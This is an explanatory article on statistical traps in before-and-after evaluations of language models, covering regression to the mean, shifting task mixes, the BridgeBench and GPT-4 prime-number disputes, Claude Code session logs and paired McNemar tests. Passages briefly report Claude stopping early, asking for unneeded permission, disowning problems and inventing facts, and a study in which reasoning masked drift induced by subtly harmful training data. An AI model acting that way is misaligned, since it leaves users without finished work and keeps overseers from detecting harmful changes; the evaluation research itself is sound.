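In the earlier example of people who each try ten prompts on a model with a 70% success rate, suppose that only the 15% who see nine or ten successes adopt the model. Their success rate averages 92% in the first week and 70% in the second. Their results really do fall by 22 percentage points, although the model is the same.

The 15% who see five or fewer successes average a 46% success rate. They would see an equally convincing recovery if they kept using the new model, but many of them will have gone back to their old one. So the public hears more about models getting worse after a good start than about models getting better after a bad one.

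A careful trial of several models has the same problem. If a team tests ten models on 20 tasks each, and every model has a true pass rate of 70%, the top scorer will pass 17 tasks on average. On the next 20 tasks, it will pass an average of 14.

### Test sets built from past failures

Many teams collect the requests their system got wrong and use them to test the next version. The old version's recorded score on such a set is zero by construction. In the Beta(2,2) example, a new version identical to the old one passes 40% of these requests, so the team may believe it has fixed 40% of its problems.

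*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, shows regression to the mean on a small scale. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried proposed questions on leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. The same models still scored above zero on the finished set, which the researchers attributed to noise in the models' answers.

Rerunning the old version on the collected failures removes this part of the illusion, because its score on the rerun will also be about 40%. But some of those failures reflect real weaknesses of the old version rather than chance, and a new version may have different weaknesses. Suppose both versions pass 50% of all requests on average, but how hard a request is for one is unrelated to how hard it is for the other. On the old version's failures, the old version then scores 40% and the new one 50%, so the new version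 looks ten points better. On a set built from the new version's failures, it would look ten points worse.

Part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, involves this kind of selection. Its makers discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the ranking of models changed with the model used as the filter, so filtering may do more than select questions that are harder for every model. It warns that a filtered set can be unfairly hard for models that share a pretrained base with the filter.

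Cacioli's data show how large the effect can be between two versions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B on the 2,000 questions. Cacioli excluded the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong and sorted the rest by Llama 3 8B's score on each.

| Old version's score on the question | Questions | Clearly improved | Clearly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
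| 80–100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |

Run-to-run noise explains only part of this. Among the questions that changed clearly, the median change was five attempts out of ten, which is more than noise usually produces. The versions differed on many individual questions, and sorting by the old score put the gains in one group and the losses in the other. A team that tested only questions the old version failed would have reported a large improvement, while one that tested only questions the old version got right, as many software teams do, would have reported a serious decline.

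OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for challenging prompts and for representative ones. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and notes that the set's error rates do not represent average traffic. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human testers. How far such a gap carries over to ordinary requests depends partly on which model's failures determined the selection.

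### Fixes that arrive when complaints peak

A team is most likely to change its prompt or ship a fix when complaints are unusually high. Suppose complaints average 200 a week with a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.5. After a week with 280 complaints, the expected number for the next week is 200 + 0.5 × 80, or 240. If the correlation halves with each further week, the expected number for the week after that is 220. A fix that did nothing would appear to have removed three quarters of the excess within two weeks.

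Medical researchers know this problem well, since patients tend to seek treatment when they feel worst. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) studied it because drinking often falls in the untreated control groups of trials. They asked 967 people in New Zealand about their drinking twice, six months apart. The higher people's scores were at the start, the more they tended to fall. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends measuring the effect in periods without any intervention. A software team can do the same by checking what happened to complaints after earlier peaks when it shipped nothing.

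Even a team that tests its fixes can mistake luck for progress if it keeps every change that scores better. Suppose a new prompt lowers the true pass rate by five points, and the team's test has a standard error of five points. The prompt will appear better 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average 2.6 points. If users later complain that the product has got worse, the team will have a test result that seems to contradict them.

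*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this in programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the best-scoring version. One of these programs, GEPA, used 16 items to choose between versions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items not used in the choice.

| Task | Gain on the 16 items (points) | Gain on the 600 other items (points) |
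|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

When the choice used 256 items, the two gains differed by at most three points. Hu and Tang's formula for the best of several rewrites has the same form as the one above. It multiplies the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite by a reliability between 0 and 1 to give the expected true lead. In experiments with the Qwen models, the true lead was 1% to 51% of the measured one when the choice used 16 items. The formula assumes fresh items for every choice, but these programs reuse the same items for many rounds, so further errors can accumulate.

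### Announcing the best of several runs

If someone runs a benchmark several times and announces the highest score, the amount by which that score is expected to exceed the true average depends on the number of runs and the standard deviation of their scores. The table assumes normally distributed scores.

| Runs | Expected excess of the best (standard deviations) | With a standard deviation of 1.5 points |
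|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best of ten runs of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym was 2.5 points above the average, compared with 2.2 predicted from the table. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the best of ten was 1.0 point above the average, compared with a predicted 1.5.

A customer who reads the best of ten scores and then runs the benchmark once has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a lower score, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Choosing the best attempt separately for each task inflates the result much more. On SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues found that taking the best of three attempts per task raised four models' scores by about eight points.

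Leaderboards select the best of many models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this exaggerates the winner's score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and compared the new winner's score on the subset with its score on all the tasks. Their estimate is the average difference, scaled down to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

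SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, and two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowered this to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. Using half a benchmark exaggerates the leader's score about 1.4 times as much as using all of it, so the 2.4-point difference would be smaller for the published leaderboards. The bias is reversed at the bottom of a ranking, so a model in last place will often seem to improve when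 tested on new tasks.

When testers rerun the same tasks, a top-ranked model tends to lose whatever advantage it got from giving unusually good answers by chance. It keeps any advantage it got from tasks that happened to suit it until testers use new ones. The model can therefore repeat its winning score on the old benchmark and still disappoint customers, even though it hasn't changed.

### How to guard against it

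The most direct protection is to select with one set of data and measure with another. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the program had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, about a tenth of the program's nominal budget. Using fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, so detecting small improvements takes several hundred fresh items.

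Retesting can also show which differences last. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested whether models reject mechanics problems that have no solution. In two comparisons, the newer version of a model rejected more of these problems than the older version, but only one of the two gaps reappeared on a retest. With 30 impossible problems, a retest can miss a real gap, so it remains uncertain whether the other gap is real.

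Testers who have collected failures should retest a random sample of the successes too, and weight each group by its share of all requests. In the Beta(2,2) example, the rise among the failures and the fall among the successes then cancel exactly. A concurrent control helps for the same reason. If half the users keep the old prompt after a peak in complaints, their complaints will fall too, so only the difference between the halves is evidence about the new prompt.

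A single bad week is also a poor baseline. For trials of pain treatments, which patients may enter during a flare, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests taking several measurements before treatment starts. Similarly, a team that notices a bad result can measure the old system again before shipping a fix, and leave that first result out of the comparison.

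A tester who can't run a retest can use the formula to shrink an extreme score towards the average. Suppose the models a team has tried on its own tasks have true pass rates averaging 65%, with a standard deviation of eight points. A new model passes 18 of 20 tasks. For a test this small, r is about 0.37, so the best estimate of the model's true pass rate is 65 + 0.37 × 25, or about 74%. If it had passed 180 of 200 tasks, r would be about 0.85 and the estimate about 86%.

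Shrinkage is more accurate on average than in any one case. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, it removed most of the average exaggeration that Hu and Tang had found, but the remaining error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The result also depends on the comparison group. Shrinking a much better new model's score toward the average of last year's models would lower it too far.

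### What regression to the mean cannot explain

Regression to the mean appears when cases are selected because of a noisy result. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes an invented trial in which 50 patients answer a questionnaire twice and their quality of life stays the same. Individual scores change, but the distribution they come from has the same mean and spread both times. Patients with extreme scores the first time tend to score closer to the mean the second time, but other patients take their places at the extremes, so the scores as a whole do not move towards the middle.

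Regression to the mean does not explain a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 60% on a random sample of all requests, provided that the time of the first measurement was not selected for its results either. The cause may be sampling error or a change in the system, the requests or the judge. If someone chose the first week because it was unusually good, however, the later score will tend to be lower even when the requests from that week were sampled at random.

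Under the formula, results on average return part of the way to the mean, or all the way if r is zero, but never beyond it. The people who adopted a model after a 92% first week should expect about 70% afterwards. If their average settles at 55% over many tasks, luck in the first week cannot explain the drop from 70% to 55%.

Cacioli uses a similar argument about the two Llama versions. Regression explains why questions with low scores improved and questions with high scores declined, but it should not favour one subject over another. Yet Llama 3.1 did worse than the older version in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. In a comparison of two Qwen versions, the newer one did worse in law and better in the other three. Cacioli concludes that these differences came from the models themselves.

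## Did the model change, or did the test?

A pass rate depends on both the model and the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. In a month when 80% of a user's tasks are easy, its pass rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. If half of the next month's tasks are hard, the pass rate falls to 70%. The user sees a 12-point fall, although the model is as good as before at both kinds of task. Testing more tasks won't help, because the fall is due to the change in the mix of tasks rather than to chance.

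Let wⱼ be the share of tasks of kind j and pⱼ the pass rate on them, with a prime marking the later period. Then:

change in pass rate = Σ(wⱼ′ − wⱼ)pⱼ + Σwⱼ′(pⱼ′ − pⱼ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix and the second is the effect of the system, and they can have opposite signs. Suppose an update raises the two pass rates to 92% and 54% while the mix shifts to half and half. The overall rate drops from 82% to 73%, because the new mix lowers it by 12 points and the update raises it by only three. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

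The usual correction applies the old mix of tasks to the new pass rates. Here that gives 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 54%, or 84.4%, a rise of 2.4 points. Someone has to sort the tasks into kinds first, preferably without knowing which ones passed. The correction misses any change within a kind, for example if this month's hard tasks are harder than last month's.

Users can cause such a shift themselves. A programmer who finds a model reliable on short scripts will probably give it larger jobs next, and it will fail more often.

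### How much do users' prompts change?

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares sets of English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It measures similarity with MAUVE, which is close to 1 when two sets of texts are alike. Pairs of randomly drawn sets averaged 0.96, while pairs of earlier and later sets averaged 0.54.

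The researchers also read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts. The later ones tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format, while the earlier ones were more casual. This difference alone can make a model seem worse. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it fully satisfies 95% of requests with one instruction but only 77% of requests with five.

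Seegmiller and Preum trained small open models on one set of prompts and tested them on another, against models trained on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o compared the answers, and the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons. The paper reports this headline result as a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in performance.

| Difference between the prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
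|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Geographic regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The disadvantage was small for changes over time. The loss rates also don't follow the similarity scores. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost twice as often. One reason may be that the training sets for different periods both included the earliest months. The study is good evidence that the mix of prompts changes within a year, but it did not measure how that affects the pass rate of a single unchanged model.

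### BridgeBench: six tasks, then thirty

Sometimes the testers change the tasks. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed" (weakened). On BridgeMind's benchmark, BridgeBench, which tests how often models fabricate claims about code, Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and its rank from second to tenth, according to VentureBeat (2026). The post spread widely and became one of the main pieces of evidence that Anthropic had secretly degraded the model.

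Paul Calcraft, an outside AI researcher, replied that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, Claude had scored 87.6% the first time and 85.4% the second. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that most of this difference came from a single fabrication and that there were no repeated runs. A community note on the original post made a similar objection.

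If every task counts equally, the 24 added tasks must have averaged about 64% for the total to be 68.3%, so they were much harder for Claude than the original six. Of the 19.3-point drop from 87.6% to 68.3%, the added tasks account for 17.1 points and the shared tasks for 2.2. *Opus 4.6 Hallucination Rate Hit 33%* (Evan-dong, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 175 questions in its 30 tasks, or about six per task. One more wrong answer therefore lowers a six-task average by almost three points, which is more than the entire drop on the shared tasks.

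If the first test consisted of the six shared tasks, its score should have been 87.6%, but BridgeMind reported 83.3%. Neither VentureBeat nor Okoth explains the difference. The two numbers could plausibly measure different things. In mid-April, BridgeBench listed both an accuracy (68.3% for Opus 4.6) and a fabrication rate (33.0%), which do not add up to exactly 100%. Okoth also mentions a claim that Claude's hallucinations had risen by 98%, which fits an increase in the fabrication rate from 16.7% to 33.0%. Since 16.7% is 100% minus 83.3%, the 83.3% may have been the share of answers without fabrications, and the 87.6% the accuracy on the same tasks. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and BridgeMind may instead have regraded the tasks. Calcraft's comparison holds either way, provided that both of his figures use the same measure.

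His figures do not prove that Claude was unchanged, because six tasks with one run each could miss a large decline. But the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed in its coding product don't support BridgeMind's claim, because none was active on April 12, according to Anthropic's dates. The company had reversed the first on April 7 and fixed the second on April 10, and it introduced the third on April 16.

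### 500 prime numbers

A test can also mislead when its items stay the same. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and the result seemed to confirm it. But as described earlier, all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and GPT-4's usual guess had switched from "prime" to "composite". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed this in AI as Normal Technology. They also reported that Zaharia had confirmed the paper wasn't alleging deliberate degradation.

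A short calculation shows why the choice of numbers matters so much. Suppose a model cannot tell primes from composites and answers "prime" with probability g, whatever the number. If a share s of the test numbers is prime, then:

accuracy = sg + (1 − s)(1 − g) = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)g

When every number is prime, s is 1 and the accuracy equals g, so the test measures only how often the model answers "prime". When half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% whatever the value of g.

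In a revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June snapshot classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The revised March figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing. If the March snapshot still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it called almost all composites prime. The results probably disagree because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about one in 20 composites between 1,000 and 20,000 fits that description. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites in that range, about two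 thirds of which are even or end in 5.

A program that checked only the last digit, and called every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5, would also score about 84% on the revised test. The March snapshot's score is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes. But Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. In the eighth, it wrongly stated that 4,323 was not divisible by 3.

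The next table applies the two snapshots' estimated accuracy on primes and composites to four mixtures of numbers. The last two rows are calculations, not published tests.

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| Half primes (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |
| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% primes) | 73% | 89% | +16 points |
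| Only composites | 70% | 99.8% | +29 points |

On whole numbers picked at random from this range, the June snapshot would have looked clearly better, because "composite" is usually the right guess.

### What the 2023 study got right

Some of the declines Chen and colleagues found do not depend on a one-sided test. They also asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. Without that request, the two snapshots scored 27.0% and 32.0%. The June snapshot had largely stopped working through the problem when asked to, and anyone who relied on that prompt got worse answers.

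Their programming test had 50 easy problems. The share of answers that passed as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the paper for not checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June solutions passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but most of its June answers would have failed in software that ran them directly.

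Format could also produce an apparent improvement. In a question-answering program built with LangChain, a software framework, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March snapshot had found the right answer but gave it in a format the program could not read.

Based on such results, Chen and colleagues argue that companies should keep testing the models they depend on, since an update meant to improve a model can break the software around it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changes in behaviour make it hard to build reliable products. The two sides differ over capability. That October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence that it had declined.

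The study also ran the same snapshot twice to see how much its answers varied at random, a check that many later comparisons lack. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 gave different answers in March and June to 27% of the questions. Between two runs of the same snapshot, answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could explain only a small part of the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this check the closest published counterpart to its own test on an unchanged model.

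### Thousands of coding sessions without a control

Logs of ordinary work have no fixed set of tasks. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD complained on GitHub that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The full supporting analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1. Claude wrote the report using benvanik's data.

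| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimated how much Claude reasoned before acting. Claude Code stopped storing the text of this reasoning in March, so the analysis used the length of each reasoning block's signature as a proxy. In 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two lengths correlated at 0.971. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters up to February 8 to about 720 in late February.

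The logs contain 234,760 tool calls, so chance is a poor explanation for changes this large. But a large sample can't show whether the cause was Claude, the work or the user. Laurenzo described a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, but the report itself describes a big change in the work. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, benvanik ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Running more sessions at once leaves less time to guide each one, which could by itself increase mistakes and interruptions.

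The baseline is also small. It has only about 1,160 edits, inferred from the 72 edits to unread files that made up 6.2% of the total, compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and 23. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the baseline's first week to 6.3 in its second. This ratio can change a lot when the work changes, because exploring unfamiliar code takes many reads and carrying out a finished plan takes many edits.

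Some of the other measures are weaker still:

- A script caught Claude 173 times after March 8 when it tried to stop early, asked for unnecessary permission or disowned a problem, and never before that date. But benvanik had added each phrase to the script after a specific incident. Like a test set built from past failures, it was bound to find more of them in the period that supplied the phrases.
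- The report counts 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, with about the same number of user prompts, and attributes much of the rise to wasted work. Its February figure of 1,498 requests is probably incomplete, because it counts 5,608 prompts in the same month and each prompt normally needs at least one request.
- The report suggests that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to load, because the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest after March 8, compared with 2.6 times before. The highest median came from 13 blocks of reasoning at one in the morning. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

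Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to the complaint and reposted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface, and that the missing text had probably misled the analysis. Missing text cannot explain the fall in February, because Claude Code still stored all of the reasoning text until March 4. Cherny also said that two changes to the default settings would have affected the measured depth of reasoning, which fits the dates better. On February 9, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and on March 3 it lowered the default effort level to medium.

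The table sets the weekly ratio of reads to edits beside the dates of Anthropic's changes.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic did | File reads per edit |
|---|---|---|
| By February 6 | Released Opus 4.6 | 21.8 in the week of January 26, then 6.3 |
| February 9 | Made adaptive thinking the default | 5.2 that week, then 2.8 |
| March 3 or 4 | Lowered the default effort | 3.2 the week before, 2.5 that week |
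| March 5 to 12 | Hid the reasoning text in stages | 2.5 in the first week, 2.2 in the second |
| March 26 | Introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 2.0 that week, then 1.6 |
| April 16 | Told Claude to write shorter answers | The logs had ended |

Anthropic later confirmed that the lower default effort, the March bug and the April instruction made results worse. But most of the decline in the logs came before all three, and before benvanik expanded to many parallel sessions, so none of these explains what happened in February.

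The release of Opus 4.6 might explain the difference in the logs. Anthropic (2026) was already correcting the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies it, on February 6. The "good" period therefore began with an older model and ended with the new one, so the logs partly compare two models. Adaptive thinking became the default only days later, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

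Some independent evidence points to adaptive thinking as a cause. Cherny examined five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all used high effort. In a later reply, posted as bcherny, he wrote that the turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. Another user did so and reported equally poor results. The five transcripts were sent in because something had gone wrong, so they can suggest a cause but cannot show how often it operates.

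Rerunning a sample of the early-February tasks in March, from the same starting code, would have kept the work the same. Running half of them with adaptive thinking and half without would have tested Cherny's explanation directly.

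## How should a before-and-after comparison be designed?

If both versions are given the same tasks, a difference in their scores can't be due to a change in the tasks. It can still be due to slower servers, a new harness, a stricter judge or chance. Testers can deal with most of these when they design the test, but can rarely correct for them afterwards.

### Writing the plan

The question "Has the model got worse?" is too vague to test. The tester has to specify the deployed system, the tasks and the measure. For example, the tester could ask whether a provider's new snapshot resolves fewer of a company's support requests than the old one when both use the same system prompt and effort setting.

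The tester also has to choose the smallest change that matters. For a team that handles 10,000 requests a week, a fall of two percentage points means 200 more failures. If the team would act on 500 extra failures but not on 200, it only has to detect a five-point fall, which takes about a sixth as many items as detecting a two-point fall.

The written plan described earlier should fix the settings and the grading method as well as the prompts, the metric, the number of runs and the threshold. Grading software can affect a score more than the model does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same.

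A dated plan also lets readers see when researchers change their minds. Singh examined published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Singh first reported that four of these claims were based on too few items, but after rereading the registered plan, corrected the count to one and published the reason.

### Running both versions together

If a tester runs the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, heavier afternoon traffic can look like a decline in the model. To avoid this, the testing software should randomly choose which version attempts each item first and run the other immediately afterwards, with the same harness and the same time and memory limits. The judge then grades all the answers in one shuffled batch, without seeing the version names.

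Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took similar care when they compared coding agents. Every machine in their main experiment ran every pairing of agent and model, so a slow machine could not put one pairing at a disadvantage. But they ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so an overnight change in the hosted service could have contributed to the larger model's better scores. Customers cannot prevent such changes, but they can run both versions in the same period so that conditions are similar.

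### When the old version is gone

Users often start to complain only after the provider has replaced the old version. If the old snapshot is still available under a dated name, the tester can run it alongside the new one. Otherwise, saved answers from the old version are the best substitute. Grading them together with the new answers rules out a change in the judge, but changes in the harness or the servers since the old answers were generated could still explain a difference in scores.

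Testers should save the result for each item, not only the total. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept its results for each condition but did not link them by task. It therefore had to compare averages from three runs per condition, although 5,000 tasks were available for a paired test.

A concurrent control helps to separate the effect of an update from everything else that changed. Suppose a team tested two model names in spring, one that the provider moves between snapshots and one pinned to a single snapshot. In autumn, on the same items, the moving name scores five points lower and the pinned name three points lower. A change that affected both, such as one to a website the tasks use, probably caused the three-point fall, which leaves about two points for the update. The subtraction adds noise. If each fall has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, their difference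 has a standard error of 1.4 points.

The choice of control determines which effects the subtraction removes. A pinned snapshot from the same provider may run on the same servers, so a server fault can lower both scores and disappear from the difference. An open model on the team's own computer would be unaffected by that fault, but its score could still shift if the tasks, the harness or the judge changed. A team that uses both controls has a better chance of finding the cause.

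### Testing a system against itself

In a same-against-same test, the tester runs the whole procedure twice on one unchanged system, as if it were two versions. Any difference between the two results must come from noise or a fault in the procedure.

Retesting a model on the same problems often reveals more noise than the totals show. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a retest, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

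A same-against-same test can also show that a threshold is too easy to cross. *SPRING-5* (2026) studied methods of repairing the documentation that agents use for software tools. With one of its models, 11.9% of comparisons between identical texts crossed the usual threshold for an improvement, so a repair method that did nothing would appear to succeed about one time in eight. The threshold for harm was crossed in 19.0% of these comparisons.

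One such comparison can show a difference near zero by luck, so it is better to make several. If the statistical test uses a 5% threshold, about 5% of the comparisons should be significant. A much higher share means the calculation underestimates the noise, perhaps because it treats related items as independent.

Testers should also check that their test can detect a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* did this by training Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model answered without reasoning first, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. A test in only one of these settings could therefore miss a change that affects users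 of the other.

API customers who can't retrain a provider's model can check their test by lowering the model's reasoning effort or substituting a smaller model. If the test doesn't detect a change that clearly makes the answers worse, it is too weak to show that an update did no harm.

### Why only flips count

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items once on each version, with these results.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
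|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 450 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 450 |

The pass rate has fallen from 51% to 49%. The versions agree on 900 items, so the whole difference comes from the 100 flips, 60 from pass to fail and 40 from fail to pass.

If neither version is better overall, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this idea in 1947. In its exact one-sided form, the p-value is the probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

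p = Σ (100 choose k) × 0.5^100, for k from 60 to 100, ≈ 0.028

A tester who treated the two scores as independent samples would get a p-value of about 0.19 from the same answers. That calculation allows for the possibility that one version happened to get harder items, which cannot happen when both get the same ones. It gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference. When few items flip, the paired standard error is approximately:

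standard error of the paired difference = √(flip rate/n)

With 100 flips in 1,000 items, this is √(0.10/1,000), or 1.0 point.

The tester should decide beforehand whether to test only for declines or for changes in either direction. Counting equally lopsided results in both directions doubles the p-value to 0.057, above the 5% threshold. Using an approximate formula can also change which side of the threshold a result falls on. Kotawala describes two models whose HellaSwag benchmark scores differed by 0.46 points. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054.

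The number of items needed to detect a change of size δ with 80% power, in a two-sided test, depends on the flip rate:

n = 7.85 × flip rate/δ²

At a flip rate of 10%, a paired test needs about 1,960 items to detect a two-point change. With independent samples and pass rates near 50%, the same comparison needs about 9,800 items per version. The difference is smaller when the two systems disagree more often. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.15. Testing the same version twice gives a first estimate of the flip rate, though a real change will usually add flips.

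Kotawala also warns of a mistake in using power calculators. Many calculators assume independent scores, and users may try to correct for pairing by multiplying the resulting sample size by one minus the correlation. With three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala checked, this gives only half the required number of items. In one example, the result is 515 instead of 1,028.

### How Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.79-point drop

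In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Kübler and colleagues used the exact one-sided test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. They compared variants of Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. The table shows five of the comparisons with the original.

| Variant | Newly failed | Newly passed | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
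|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Original on different processors | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version of the model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.0000169 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The p-value for KV-FP8 would be about 0.04 if the two scores came from independent samples. Pairing also makes it practical to test for a drop of this size. At a 9% flip rate, a paired test needs about 11,400 items to detect it with 80% power, instead of the roughly 60,000 per version calculated earlier for independent samples.

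Flips alone are not evidence of harm, since rerunning the original model produced 331 of them, 328 on the mathematics benchmark. FP8 and KV-FP8 flipped almost the same share of items, but only KV-FP8 turned clearly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Kübler and colleagues therefore reject two rules of thumb from earlier research. Treating a flip rate of 5% as a warning would wrongly flag FP8, and treating any accuracy loss of up to two points as negligible would miss KV-FP8.

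The exact test keeps false alarms at or below 5% for any number of flips, because it uses the exact probabilities of the coin tosses. Several benchmarks together need a rule for combining their results, and the researchers propose three:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks, and works best when a decline affects all of them.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of decline and uses simulation to allow for having picked it. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
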